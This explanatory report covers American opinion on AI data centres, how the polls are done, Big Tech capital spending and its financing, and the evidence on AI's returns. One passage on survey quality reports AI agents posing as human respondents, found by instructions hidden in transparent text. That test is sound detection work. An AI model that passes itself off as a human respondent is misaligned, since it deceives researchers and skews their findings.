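# Public opinion on AI and the gap between infrastructure spending and visible returns

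## What the question is and how opinion is measured

Data centres are buildings full of computers that store data and run online services. Companies have built them for decades, but now build new ones mainly for artificial intelligence (AI). The largest American technology companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI infrastructure, meaning data centres, their chips, and the power supply and networks that serve them. More Americans expect AI to harm their country than to help it, and most of those with an opinion do not want a data centre near their home.

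Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, has suggested how AI spending and public opinion might be connected. On 20 January 2026, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, he told Larry Fink, head of the asset manager BlackRock, that AI has to change outcomes for people, communities, countries and industries. Otherwise, he said, the industry would "quickly lose even the social permission" to use energy, a scarce resource, to generate tokens, the fragments of words that AI models read and produce. According to the transcript in dig.watch's *Conversation with Satya Nadella, CEO of Microsoft* (2026), the outcomes he listed were health, education, public sector efficiency and the competitiveness of firms large and small. He applied a similar test to the fear that AI is a financial bubble, saying a telltale sign would be "if all we're talking about are the tech firms".

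"Social permission" is close to an older term, "social licence", which means the public's informal consent to an activity. Without that consent, governments may deny permits or pass laws against the activity. A company usually learns that it lacks a social licence when a council votes down its project. The University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Project* applies the idea to data centres, arguing that developers treated land, water and electricity as critical resources in their planning but assumed that public opinion was not critical.

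Nadella's warning can be tested as two claims, that public opinion depends on the returns people can see from AI and that policy depends on public opinion. Nadella spoke only of outcomes improving, but a country's firms can become more competitive without voters noticing, and opinion can respond only to what people notice or believe. The first claim therefore has to be about visible returns, which are benefits that an ordinary person can recognise and connect with the spending. Nadella's commercial interest is a reason to check his warning, though not a reason to think it wrong. He recommends that every firm and country adopt AI quickly, and Microsoft sells AI as one of the hyperscalers, the few companies (chiefly Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta) that run computing at the largest scale.

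AI infrastructure spending can affect politics and public trust through a series of steps, any of which can fail. Companies spend, the spending produces something of value, people notice it, and what they notice shapes their view of AI and data centers. That view then influences permits, laws, elections, and trust in companies and governments.

Spending on AI infrastructure may produce little. Angelo (2026), in *Satya Nadella's biggest AI bubble warning yet*, cites a survey by the accounting firm PwC in which 56% of chief executives reported getting nothing out of AI. The spending may also produce value that nobody traces back to it. One of Nadella's examples was a drug that reaches the market because AI sped up the clinical trial, where a patient taking the drug would not see AI's role. In Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*, 55% of people who wanted a data centre nearby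 mentioned jobs as a reason, and far fewer mentioned anything AI might do for them. People may also notice the benefits without changing their view of data centres. In Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026), 60% of heavy AI users opposed a data centre in their area, against 64% of people who never used AI.

Another possible explanation, which Nadella leaves out, is that neighbours object to the local effects of data centres, whatever AI achieves elsewhere. Half of the opponents in Gallup's survey mentioned the resources that data centres consume, and others mentioned noise, traffic or higher bills. Either explanation could account for today's opposition, so opposition alone can't show which is right. If Nadella is right, better medicine and schools should soften people's views, but under the other explanation, only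 changing how data centres affect the people nearby would do so.

AI needs so many data centres because training and running models both take a lot of computing. To train a model, developers use thousands of specialised chips to process enormous amounts of text and other data for weeks or months, adjusting billions of numbers inside the model. The chips exchange results constantly, so they have to sit close together, which favours very large sites. Running the finished model takes more computing because, unlike a website that can store a page once and send out copies, a model calculates each answer afresh, token by token. A model that works for hours on a software project produces far more tokens than one that answers a single question. Nadella calls data centres "token factories" for this reason. He said the price of tokens was halving every three months, but people may use more tokens as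 they get cheaper, so efficiency need not reduce the number of buildings. Data centres also need land, a large connection to the grid, and cooling, often with water, because the chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat.

### How to read the polls

Most surveys on data centres cover only the United States, and they differ in quality. The first thing to check is how the pollster found the respondents. In a probability panel, the pollster chooses them. Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American polling organisation, draws home addresses at random and invites people by letter, and nobody can join uninvited. In an opt-in panel, people volunteer, often through an online advertisement that promises a small payment. Pew's *Q&A* on the subject, from May 2026, estimates that a cheater with five fake accounts, each completing 200 opt-in surveys a day at a dollar per survey, could make $30,000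 a month, compared with about $22 on Pew's own panel.

Some people give false answers to opt-in polls. Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, put trap questions to 11,114 opt-in respondents in November 2024. Ten per cent said they had visited the International Space Station, and 9% said they had received payments from a government agency that closed in 1920. Altogether 18% fell for at least one of four traps, and no screening method Mercer tried removed the problem completely. Bogus respondents tend to answer "yes" to everything and disproportionately claim to be under 30 or Hispanic, so opt-in polls are weakest on the sort of finding that makes headlines, such as what young people think. Pew's methodologists accept that opt-in and probability polls can give similar results for the broad opinion of all adults.

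Mercer's data come from 2024, before AI agents could easily fill in surveys. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, hid tests for such agents in a survey, including instructions in transparent text that software reads but people do not see. Across seven online platforms, the share of respondents who failed ranged from 6% on Prolific to 41% on Amazon's MTurk, with 8.6% on Verasight, compared with 2.4% of people who took the survey in person. Some of those who failed will be people who pasted in answers, so these are not exact counts of AI agents. Respondents who failed also rated the use of AI to complete surveys as much more ethical than the others did, so including them in polls about AI would probably make the public look friendlier to AI than it is.

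The second thing to check is the margin of error, which measures how far a result may be from the truth because the pollster asked only some people. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed a probability panel of 1,330 adults. For a perfectly random sample of that size and an answer near 50%, the margin at the usual 95% confidence level is 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 1,330), or 2.7 percentage points. Real samples are never perfectly random, and pollsters give some respondents more weight so that the sample matches the population in traits such as age and education. This weighting makes the result less precise by an amount called the design effect, which is 1.68 for the Annenberg survey. Multiplying 2.7 by the square root of 1.68 gives the 3.5 points that Annenberg reports. The 1,330 people therefore provide about as much information as 790 perfectly random ones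 would.

A smaller reported margin of error does not always mean a better poll. Napolitan News Service (2026) reported ±3.1 points for a survey of 1,000 registered voters, which is what the standard formula gives with no allowance for weighting. Gallup (2026) reported ±4 for a sample of the same size because it included that allowance. The calculation has no proper basis for opt-in samples, since it assumes random selection. *Opt-in Online Research* (Langer, 2026) quotes the American Association for Public Opinion Research, the pollsters' professional body, which calls a margin of sampling error on such a sample "misleading".

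The difference between two polls has a larger margin of error than either poll alone, because both can be off. If each has a margin of 3.5 points, their results need to differ by about 5 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Annenberg found that opposition to local data centres rose from 49% in the spring of 2026 to 61% in the summer, a change well above that threshold. The share expecting AI to affect the country badly fell from 42% to 39%, which could be due to chance. Estimates for small groups are less precise. For example, the spring survey included only 115 political independents, and the margin for them is around 12 points.

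This arithmetic doesn't account for differences in the questions themselves, which is where the polls on data centres diverge most. In February and March 2026, Annenberg asked whether people would oppose or support new data centres in their area and let them answer "neither". In the same weeks, Gallup asked people by telephone whether they would favour or oppose one "to support artificial intelligence" and offered no neutral answer.

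| Share of US adults | Annenberg Public Policy Center | Gallup |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly support | 7% | 7% |
| All support | 21% | 27% |
| Neither, or no opinion | 30% | 3% |
| All oppose | 49% | 71% |
| Strongly oppose | 31% | 48% |

Total opposition differs by 22 points between the two polls, far more than any margin of error. Much of the gap probably comes from the "neither" option. *The Effects of Offering a Middle Response Option with Opinion Questions* (Kalton, Roberts and Holt, 1980) reports six tests in which a random half of the sample was offered a middle option, which substantially raised the share of neutral answers. Many people who pick "neither" may have no settled view, and *Middle alternatives revisited* examines the answer as a way of saying "I don't know". That fits data centres, which many Americans are unsure about or unfamiliar with, according to Pew surveys reported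 in *Americans' views of data centers have turned more negative* (Kennedy, 2026). Among respondents who took a side, the two polls nearly agree, with 70% opposed in Annenberg's survey and 72% in Gallup's.

The "neither" option probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because strong opposition also differs by 17 points, and people with strong feelings have little reason to choose "neither". Gallup's question came in a survey about the environment, after respondents had said how much they worried about the environmental impact of AI data centres. It named AI, and an interviewer read it aloud. Of these differences, naming AI seems to matter least. Change Research (2026) tested two versions of a question on building data centres nationally and found 35% support and 55% opposition when the wording mentioned AI, and 37% and 51% when it did not.

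A flattering description may affect answers more. In May 2026 Napolitan News Service told voters that data centres power the high-speed internet behind remote work, education, telehealth and streaming, then asked about one in their community. 49% were in favour and 40% opposed. A percentage for "public opposition" therefore means little without the question's wording and answer options. The safest evidence of a change in opinion comes from one pollster asking the same question twice.

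### Correlation and experiment

A poll can accurately measure what people think without showing why they think it. *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices*, from Harvard University's Salata Institute, describes a November 2025 survey by the polling firm YouGov. It asked 1,000 Americans how a large facility would affect electricity prices, pollution, jobs, economic growth and quality of life in their area, and whether they would support various projects nearby, including a data centre. Surveys of this design can show that people who expect a benefit are more supportive than people who do not, but this correlation has several possible causes. Expecting jobs may make someone support the project. Or someone who already likes the project, perhaps because they trust the company or are loyal to a politician who backs it, may assume that it will bring jobs.

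Analysts try to account for other differences between groups by adding controls, which means comparing people who are alike in those respects. Annenberg found that frequent AI users take a less gloomy view of AI, and this held after controls for party, age, gender, education, income, race and religion. But analysts can control only for what the survey measured. Curiosity about new technology, for instance, might lead someone both to use AI and to think well of it, and demographic questions don't measure curiosity.

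A survey experiment avoids this problem by dividing respondents at random, giving each group a different question or piece of information, and comparing the answers. With enough people, random assignment makes the groups similar on average, even in traits nobody measured, so a difference in answers larger than chance would produce can be attributed to what the pollster changed. Kalton and colleagues tested the middle option this way. The University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* includes an experiment that randomly assigned respondents to four conditions and measured their views before and after, to find out what kinds of company investment the public would prefer. Asking twice lets researchers measure each person's change and so detect smaller effects, though some people will stick to their first answer to be consistent.

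Experiments also have weaknesses. They need large groups, because with two groups of 500 people, a gap of less than about 6 points could easily be chance. Respondents may guess what the researchers hope to find. The largest difficulty in testing Nadella's claim is that the treatment is usually a few sentences on a screen, saying for example that AI has shortened drug trials, whereas visible returns would reach people over years, through their doctors, wages and electricity bills. An experiment can show that information about benefits changes answers that day, but it is much harder to test whether the benefits themselves would gradually change opinion.

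## How much is being spent and who owns it

Of the steps between AI spending and public trust, the spending is the easiest to measure, because public companies have to report it every quarter. They report it as capital expenditure, or capex, which is money spent on long-lived assets such as buildings and chips rather than on running costs such as salaries and electricity. Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Microsoft and Meta (which owns Facebook and Instagram) had a combined capex of about $410 billion in 2025. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that for 2026, Amazon expects to spend $220 billion, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. The total is up to $740 billion, about 80% more than in 2025.

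The plans grew during the year. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) compares the companies' guidance (their forecasts to investors) from January and October.

| Company | 2026 capex, as forecast in January | 2026 capex, as forecast in October |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | over $140 billion (Fitzgerald's estimate) | $170 billion |
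| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Total | over $640 billion | $720–740 billion |

Microsoft's October figure is $5 billion below its July figure, a drop the company attributed to suppliers delivering capacity late. The four companies spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. They would have to spend about as much in the fourth quarter to reach the low end of their forecasts.

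The United States has roughly 342 million residents, so $740 billion is nearly $2,200 for each of them. That figure only gives a sense of scale, because the money is private and comes from the companies' earnings and, increasingly, from borrowing. Part of it is spent in other countries, and some of it has little to do with AI. Amazon's cloud computing division, AWS, accounted for $51 billion of the company's $79 billion in spending in the third quarter, and much of the rest goes to things like warehouses and delivery.

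Adding SpaceX, which includes Elon Musk's AI developer xAI, brings Quiroz-Gutierrez's total to $828 billion, not far below the roughly $1 trillion that the United States is spending on defence this fiscal year. The research firm TrendForce leaves out SpaceX but adds Oracle and four Chinese companies (ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu) to the four American hyperscalers. It expects these nine companies to spend $957 billion in 2026, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. On these figures, the four American hyperscalers account for about three-quarters of that.

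Total spending will almost certainly rise in 2027. Alphabet has told investors to expect capex to "increase significantly", and Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more". *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026) reports an S&P Global forecast of $1.2 trillion for the industry, while TrendForce expects more than $1.5 trillion from its nine companies. Some of the increase will come from higher prices rather than extra computing power. *Cloud Providers’ 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that TrendForce expects more expensive components to raise the average price of a rack of AI servers.

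Much of what they buy also wears out quickly. In the third quarter, Alphabet put about 65% of its spending on technical infrastructure into servers and networking equipment, which generally last six years, and 35% into data centres, which last between seven and 40. A company pays for a server upfront but deducts the cost from its profits gradually over the server's life. If it buys $60 billion of six-year servers, its cash falls by $60 billion that year but its profit falls by only about $10 billion. It can therefore report large profits while using up its cash.

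For this reason, investors look at free cash flow, the cash a company's operations bring in minus its capex. Fitzgerald puts the four companies' combined free cash flow at $62 billion for the year to September 2026, down from $209 billion a year earlier. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta all had negative free cash flow in the third quarter. Capex explains only part of this, since Alphabet also paid a European Commission fine and bought inventory for the AI chip systems it sells. But Meta had free cash flow of minus $2.1 billion that quarter despite a net profit of $9.9 billion.

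### Commitments for later years

Annual capex leaves out most of what the companies have promised to pay in future. In October 2026 Bloomberg found more than $3 trillion of such commitments in the filings of the four hyperscalers and Oracle (Stanciuc, 2026, *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion*). About $1.3 trillion is for leases that have yet to start, and $1.9 trillion is for other orders, including equipment, buildings and energy. Alphabet has more than $1 trillion of the total, nearly eight times its level a year earlier, and Meta has more than $800 billion. A similar count in July, without Oracle, came to $2.4 trillion.

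Some of the $3 trillion is due soon and some over decades. Nearly half of Meta's share is for data centre leases that have not begun, with payments running for up to 30 years, according to ifeng's *AI基建掀起军备竞赛* (2026), a Chinese summary of Bloomberg's report. The total also includes things other than data centres, such as parts for Meta's consumer devices and content licences at Alphabet and Amazon. But Bloomberg left out existing leases and debts, which are large, and Microsoft's order figures date from the end of June. Adding the $3 trillion to the capex forecasts would count some spending twice. For example, when Alphabet receives chips that it ordered last year, the order moves from its commitments to its capex.

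These commitments spread the risk well beyond the companies that make them. Axios' *Why Big Tech's AI spending is bigger than you think* (2026) explains how, drawing on a Morgan Stanley analysis. A developer signs a long lease with a hyperscaler before building the data centre. Lenders then finance the construction because a company with a strong credit rating has promised to pay the rent. The hyperscaler pays nothing and records no debt until the lease starts. Suppliers can borrow against purchase orders in the same way.

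Morgan Stanley found that seven companies (the four hyperscalers, Oracle, and the chipmakers Nvidia and Broadcom) have roughly $3 trillion of commitments that do not appear on their balance sheets, on top of about $770 billion in debt and leases that do. The commitments are mostly contracts, but companies could try to renegotiate them. A company that did might get out of part of its commitment, while the developer it had contracted with would still owe its lenders the full amount.

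Meta, for example, owns 20% of its data centre projects in Louisiana and Texas, according to Fitzgerald. It has agreed to put up 20% of the expected $41 billion cost, or about $8 billion, and to rent the buildings from 2028 and 2029. Other investors and lenders would provide the remaining $33 billion or so.

Oracle was the first of these companies whose free cash flow turned negative because of AI data centres. It expects to return to positive free cash flow in 2028 and, ifeng reports, plans to have suppliers finance some equipment and customers pay in advance. The credit rating agency S&P Global Ratings expects the combined free operating cash flow of Oracle, SpaceX and the four hyperscalers to be negative in 2026 and 2027 and to recover only in 2029, according to Sina's *标普：超大规模云服务商AI基础设施投资2027年将超1.3万亿美元* (2026).

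Borrowing on this scale could affect people who have no stake in AI. Aleksandar Tomic, an economist at Boston College, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that it could raise the cost of borrowing for other businesses, and that a downturn among the technology giants could spread through the economy. Both outcomes depend on whether the data centres earn enough to cover the debts.

### Who receives the money and who owns the companies

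Chip and server makers benefit first, since equipment takes the largest part of the budget. TrendForce expects revenue from AI servers to approach $920 billion in 2027. Nvidia, which designs most of the specialised chips, receives a large part of this, and Axios notes that the hyperscalers' purchase commitments are future revenue for memory chipmakers such as Micron. Construction firms earn their money during building and energy companies over a longer period, although Alphabet and others have already signed contracts for future power.

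Some of the spending is circular. Nvidia sells chips to AI companies and also invests in them, as ComSoc Techblog's *Will Nvidia’s Retreat from Circular Financing Deals Curtail the AI CAPEX* describes, so an AI company can use Nvidia's money to buy or rent Nvidia's chips. This makes demand look stronger than it would if all customers paid out of their own revenue. Suppliers in many industries finance their customers, so the demand isn't necessarily fake, but if an AI company fails, Nvidia loses as both an investor and a supplier.

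The hyperscalers also depend on a few customers. OpenAI and Anthropic, the developers of ChatGPT and Claude, account for more than $1 trillion of an estimated $2 trillion in orders that the big cloud companies have not yet fulfilled, according to ComSoc Techblog's *Ookla*. Those orders are the main evidence that the new data centres will have paying users, and about half of them depend on whether two young companies can keep raising or earning enough money.

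Shareholders of the hyperscalers get cash later than the suppliers do. A company cannot spend the same money on data centres and on share buybacks, in which it buys its own shares and so raises the value of those that remain. Shareholders can still gain early if the share price rises in expectation of future profits, which is how most have benefited from AI so far.

Those gains depend heavily on a few companies. Economists use the term capital concentration when spending, ownership and profits lie with a small group of firms and their shareholders. At the end of 2025, seven technology companies (Nvidia, Apple, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Tesla) made up about a third of the value of the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies, up from about an eighth ten years earlier. Savers who buy a fund that tracks the index therefore put about a third of their money into those seven,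 whatever they think of AI. On 30 October 2026, the companies in the Nasdaq 100, a technology-heavy index, lost more than $1 trillion in value, partly because of worries about AI spending and a poor forecast from the chipmaker Intel.

Most households gain or lose little on days like that. The US Federal Reserve estimates in its Distributional Financial Accounts that in 2025 the richest 10% of American households held about 87% of all household-owned shares and mutual funds, and the richest 1% held about half. The poorer half held about 1%. If AI raises the value of all these holdings by the same percentage, about $87 of every $100 gained goes to the richest tenth and about $1 to the poorer half.

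These figures make ownership look somewhat narrower than it is, because the Federal Reserve counts workplace retirement accounts, such as 401(k) plans, under pensions. In its 2022 survey of household finances, 58% of families owned some shares when retirement accounts were included. But a typical family owns so few that its gain from rising share prices is small compared with a change in wages or household bills. Most ordinary savers have also been unable to invest directly in OpenAI and Anthropic, which grew as private companies. Anthropic was not due to price its first public share sale until November 2026.

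### Investors' doubts

Professional investors are increasingly unsure that the spending will pay off. In Bank of America's monthly survey for February 2026, a record 35% of global fund managers said companies were spending too much on AI, according to Axios' *Investors are falling out of love with AI*. In the same period, 54% of Americans said in a YouGov/Economist poll that companies were investing too much in AI. The public was therefore more sceptical than the fund managers, though the two surveys may have worded the question differently. Announcements of higher AI spending used to push up a company's share price, but Amazon's fell by nearly 16% in the weeks after it announced its $200 billion plan.

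By November the share of fund managers who thought companies were overinvesting had reached a record 38%, according to Eastmoney's *美银基金经理调查* (2026). Kommersant's *Bank of America* (2026) reports that 34% named an AI bubble as the biggest risk to the world economy, up from 23% in October. Fifty-two percent expected at least one hyperscaler to announce a capex cut within six months. Only 16% wanted companies to increase capital spending, the lowest share since May 2020, according to *Fund Managers Cut Their Tech Overweight by the Most Since 2006* (2026). Thirty-eight percent thought a credit crisis was most likely to begin in the hyperscalers' bonds, compared with 30% for private credit.

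The rise from 35% to 38% is weak evidence on its own. Bank of America surveyed 169 managers between 6 and 12 November, according to Eastmoney's *美银全球基金经理调查* (2026), and even a random sample of that size has a margin of error of about 7 points. The managers' holdings are stronger evidence. In October, the share of managers holding more technology stock than their benchmark exceeded the share holding less by 37 points. That gap fell to 12 points in November, the largest monthly fall since June 2006.

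More managers are still overweight in technology shares than underweight, though. Only 3% predict a recession, and they keep an unusually low 3.6% of their assets in cash. This suggests they expect lower returns from AI rather than a crash.

Company executives say that investors are judging AI spending over too short a period. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, compares it with the early days of AWS, when Amazon spent heavily for years before demand caught up, according to The Next Web's *Big Tech holds nearly $2.4 trillion in spending commitments for AI*. AWS now brings in more than $40 billion a quarter. But building AWS cost a fraction of what the industry is spending on AI, so its success is weak evidence that spending on this scale will pay off.

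Overinvestment is a judgement about profit, so the public could still benefit even if the fund managers are right. If companies build more data centres than they can fill, they will probably have to cut the price of computing, and people who use AI would gain some of what shareholders lose. Conversely, shareholders could make large profits from AI that most people find no use for.

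## What AI has returned so far and why much of it is hard to see

Profits from AI and benefits to the public can diverge, so they need to be measured separately. Customers' payments are the easiest return to measure. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*) and OpenAI had $10 billion (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*). The four hyperscalers spent more than $210 billion on capex in the same quarter, so the two leading AI developers took in about 13 cents for every dollar the hyperscalers invested.

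That ratio leaves out a lot of what AI earns. The research group Epoch AI, in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, estimates that much of the world's AI computing power is used by others besides the top developers. Meta, for instance, uses AI to choose the posts and advertisements people see, and books the result as advertising revenue. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) cites a wider estimate from the newsletter Exponential View, covering revenue from all generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or code. The newsletter put this revenue at an annual rate of about $175 billion in June and now says it is approaching $200 billion. The June figure counts each payment once, even when a cloud company passes part of it on to the model's developer.

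Much larger figures for "the AI market" also circulate. *Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue* compares 2025 figures ranging from the $37 billion American businesses spent on generative AI to the $1.48 trillion the consultancy Gartner forecast for all AI spending worldwide. Gartner's total includes servers and chips, so anyone who compares it with capex to measure returns is counting the spending as its own return.

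### Revenue against spending

A data centre earns money for years, so it would be unfair to the companies to compare $200 billion of yearly revenue with $730 billion of capex, the middle of the hyperscalers' forecasts for 2026. A better yardstick is depreciation, the part of an asset's cost that a company deducts from its profit each year. Suppose that 65% of the $730 billion buys equipment that lasts six years, and 35% buys buildings that last 25 years. The equipment assumption follows Alphabet's third-quarter accounts. The building assumption follows the lifetime that Microsoft adopted for its data centres in July 2026, up from 15 years, according to *Big Tech Spent Over $1 Trillion on AI* (Lair, 2026).

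- Equipment: 0.65 × $730 billion ÷ 6 = $79 billion a year
- Buildings: 0.35 × $730 billion ÷ 25 = $10 billion a year

One year's spending therefore adds about $89 billion to the companies' annual costs until the early 2030s. Their existing depreciation was about $116 billion a year in June, nearly double the level two years earlier, according to *AI支出热潮是否正在埋下“贬值定时炸弹”？* (2026) from the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. The total of roughly $205 billion a year is about the same as the generative AI industry's annual revenue, which also has to pay for electricity, staff and research. This comparison somewhat overstates the burden, because some of these assets are warehouses and ordinary cloud servers that earn revenue without AI.

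The result depends heavily on how long chips last. If equipment lasts four years, the $89 billion becomes $129 billion. Michael Burry, the investor made famous by *The Big Short*, estimates that the largest technology companies will understate their depreciation by about $176 billion from 2026 to 2028 because they assume lives that are too long. *Hyperscaler depreciation* (Cooper, 2026) finds the companies' estimates reasonable. Amazon has cut its assumption from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development, while Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta have kept six. *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (Rajgopal, 2026) points out that a chip may still work after six years but have earned too little on the investment.

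The companies' best answer is their revenue growth. OpenAI's revenue rose from $3.7 billion in 2024 to $13 billion in 2025, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026). The company expects $35 billion for 2026 and about $105 billion for 2027. At that pace, revenue would soon exceed the depreciation calculated above. You and Bye know of almost no company that has grown so fast at such a size.

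Growth has already slowed, though. Anthropic's revenue grew 144% in the second quarter and 47% in the third. Its most quoted figure, an $81 billion "run rate" at the end of October, is a month or so of sales scaled up to a year. It recorded $33.2 billion in revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI covered its costs in the third quarter. Anthropic's operating loss was $567 million, after a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching its employees' charitable gifts. OpenAI lost about $13.5 billion, more than its revenue, and expects to use up $45 billion of cash this year.

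The cloud companies' results look better. Chittum (2026) reported in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* that Google Cloud's revenue more than doubled in the third quarter and that revenue at Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, rose 48%. Microsoft's finance chief said demand still exceeded supply. But OpenAI and Anthropic pay their cloud bills partly with investors' money, so some of this revenue comes from investors in AI rather than its users.

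### Productivity and pay

AI could be worth more to the economy than its sellers earn from it. If so, the gain should eventually appear in labour productivity, which is output per hour of work. American productivity grew at an annualised rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest since 2020, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). The actual rise over the three months was about 1.2%, which would amount to 4.9% if it continued for a year. The Bureau's first estimate, published five weeks earlier, was an annualised 3.6%, as reported in Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). Because a revision can change the figure by 1.3 points, it is poor evidence by itself.

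Productivity growth is steadier over longer periods. Productivity rose 2.4% over the year to the third quarter. Since the end of 2019 it has grown 2.3% a year, compared with 1.5% a year from 2007 to 2019 and 2.2% since 1947. Growth has therefore recovered from a weak period to about its long-run average. AI may have contributed, but ChatGPT appeared only in November 2022, almost three years into the recovery, and the Bureau's statistics do not separate AI from other causes. Mutikani (2026), in *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher*, describes large gains from AI as something economists expect, which fits the official data.

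Little of the recent improvement in productivity has shown up in workers' pay. Output per hour rose 2.4% over the year, while hourly compensation after inflation rose 0.7%, though the two figures use different price indexes, which may account for some of the gap. Labour's share of output, the part that goes to workers as pay and benefits, fell to 52.7%, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Employers added an average of only 63,000 jobs a month in the quarter. A national productivity boom could therefore be real and still bring most households no noticeable benefit.

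### What firms and workers report

In February 2026 news outlets reported that 80% of firms had seen no effect from AI, as in The Star's *Tech leaders are all in on AI. The public, not so much*, reprinted from The New York Times. The figure comes from *Firm Data on AI*, a working paper by Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues for the US National Bureau of Economic Research. They asked nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia how AI had affected jobs and productivity at their own firms over the past three years. Greenberg, writing for the news site Digit, reports that 90% saw no effect on employment and 89% saw none on productivity, which is consistent with about 80% seeing no change in either. The paper was revised in March, according to People Matters' *90% of firms see no measurable AI impact on productivity or jobs*, and its summary now gives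 the figure as nine in ten.

The finding is weaker than it sounds. The three years begin around early 2023, when few firms had adopted generative AI, and end before the surge in coding agents, AI systems that write and test software largely by themselves, which You and Bye date to the end of 2025. Although 69% of the firms use AI, that can mean a few employees draft emails with it, and the executives themselves average 1.5 hours a week. An executive also has no easy way to tell that sales per employee would have been half a per cent lower without AI. On the other hand, executives have good reason to present their AI projects as successes. Fortune counts 374 companies in the S&P 500 that mentioned AI on calls with investors, most of them favourably, so the fact that so few executives claimed an effect in a research survey is still some evidence that effects were rare.

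The same executives expect AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, raise output by 0.8% and cut employment by 0.7%, which ITPro equates to 1.75 million jobs. Employees expected AI to increase employment by 0.5%. A late-2025 survey of large companies by the advisory firm Teneo, reported by TechSpot, found that fewer than half of their AI projects had paid off, but 68% of their chief executives planned to spend more.

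Studies of individual workers usually find larger gains. *Experimental evidence on the productivity effects of generative artificial intelligence* (Noy and Zhang, 2023) reports an experiment in which 453 professionals did writing tasks and a random half could use ChatGPT. Those with ChatGPT took 40% less time, and graders rated their work 18% higher. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) covers about 5,000 customer-support agents whose employer introduced an AI assistant. Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour, and the least experienced gained most.

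These gains are smaller for a whole firm than for a single task, for two reasons. First, most people spend only part of the week on tasks that AI speeds up, and many do not use it at all. *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2025) estimates from a November 2024 survey that Americans who used generative AI at work saved 5.4% of their hours, or 1.4% across all workers, including non-users. Second, the firm has to use the saved time to produce something it can sell. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) linked a survey of 25,000 Danish workers to official records. Users reported saving about 3% of their time, but neither their earnings nor their recorded hours changed.

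Reports of saved time can also be wrong. In a 2025 trial by the evaluation group METR, 16 experienced software developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI, yet believed afterwards that it had made them 20% faster. The trial was small and used tools from early 2025, so it is a poor guide to how today's coding agents affect developers' speed. It is more useful as evidence that people can misjudge how much time AI saves them.

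Managers can also slow AI adoption. Merritt, Dominski and colleagues (2025), in *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI*, randomly assigned 2,000 American and British managers to watch a two-minute video about AI replacing workers, one about productivity gains, or a neutral one. The video about replacing workers lowered managers' intention to adopt or promote AI by 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations, so about two in three of those who watched it scored below the neutral group's average. It also made them less inclined to hire. The productivity video had no effect on average, probably because most managers already believed in those gains. The experiment measured intentions minutes after a video, so it can't show how many projects managers have stalled.

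### Value that people do not pay for

A person who uses a free chatbot to understand a medical letter gains something, but no company records a sale. Economists measure such gains as consumer surplus, which is what a service is worth to each user minus the price, added up over all users.

Suppose a month of a chatbot is worth $100 to one person, $30 to another and $5 to a third, and that it costs $20. The first two subscribe. Revenue is $40, and the consumer surplus is (100 − 20) + (30 − 20) = $90. If the company then makes the service free, all three use it and the surplus rises to $135, while revenue falls to zero. Gross domestic product (GDP), which adds up what a country produces mainly at market prices, includes the $40 loss but not the $45 gain to users. It would fall further if the first person stopped paying a tutor. Statisticians try to correct for falling prices and better quality,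 but a service that starts out free has no price to correct.

Parekh (2026) notes in *Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard* that hundreds of millions of people use AI every day and most of them pay nothing. Paying customers benefit too, through competition. Price cuts and discounts lowered Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, saving its customers that amount.

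A free service has no market price to reveal V, so researchers estimate it with online choice experiments. Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers (2019), in *Using massive online choice experiments to measure changes in well-being*, asked thousands of Americans whether they would keep a service or give it up for a period in return for a randomly chosen payment. A person's willingness to accept is the smallest payment for which they would give up the service, and the median is the payment at which half of people accept. For a month without Facebook, the median was $48 in 2016. The researchers carried out some of the Facebook choices for real, which gave people a reason to answer honestly.

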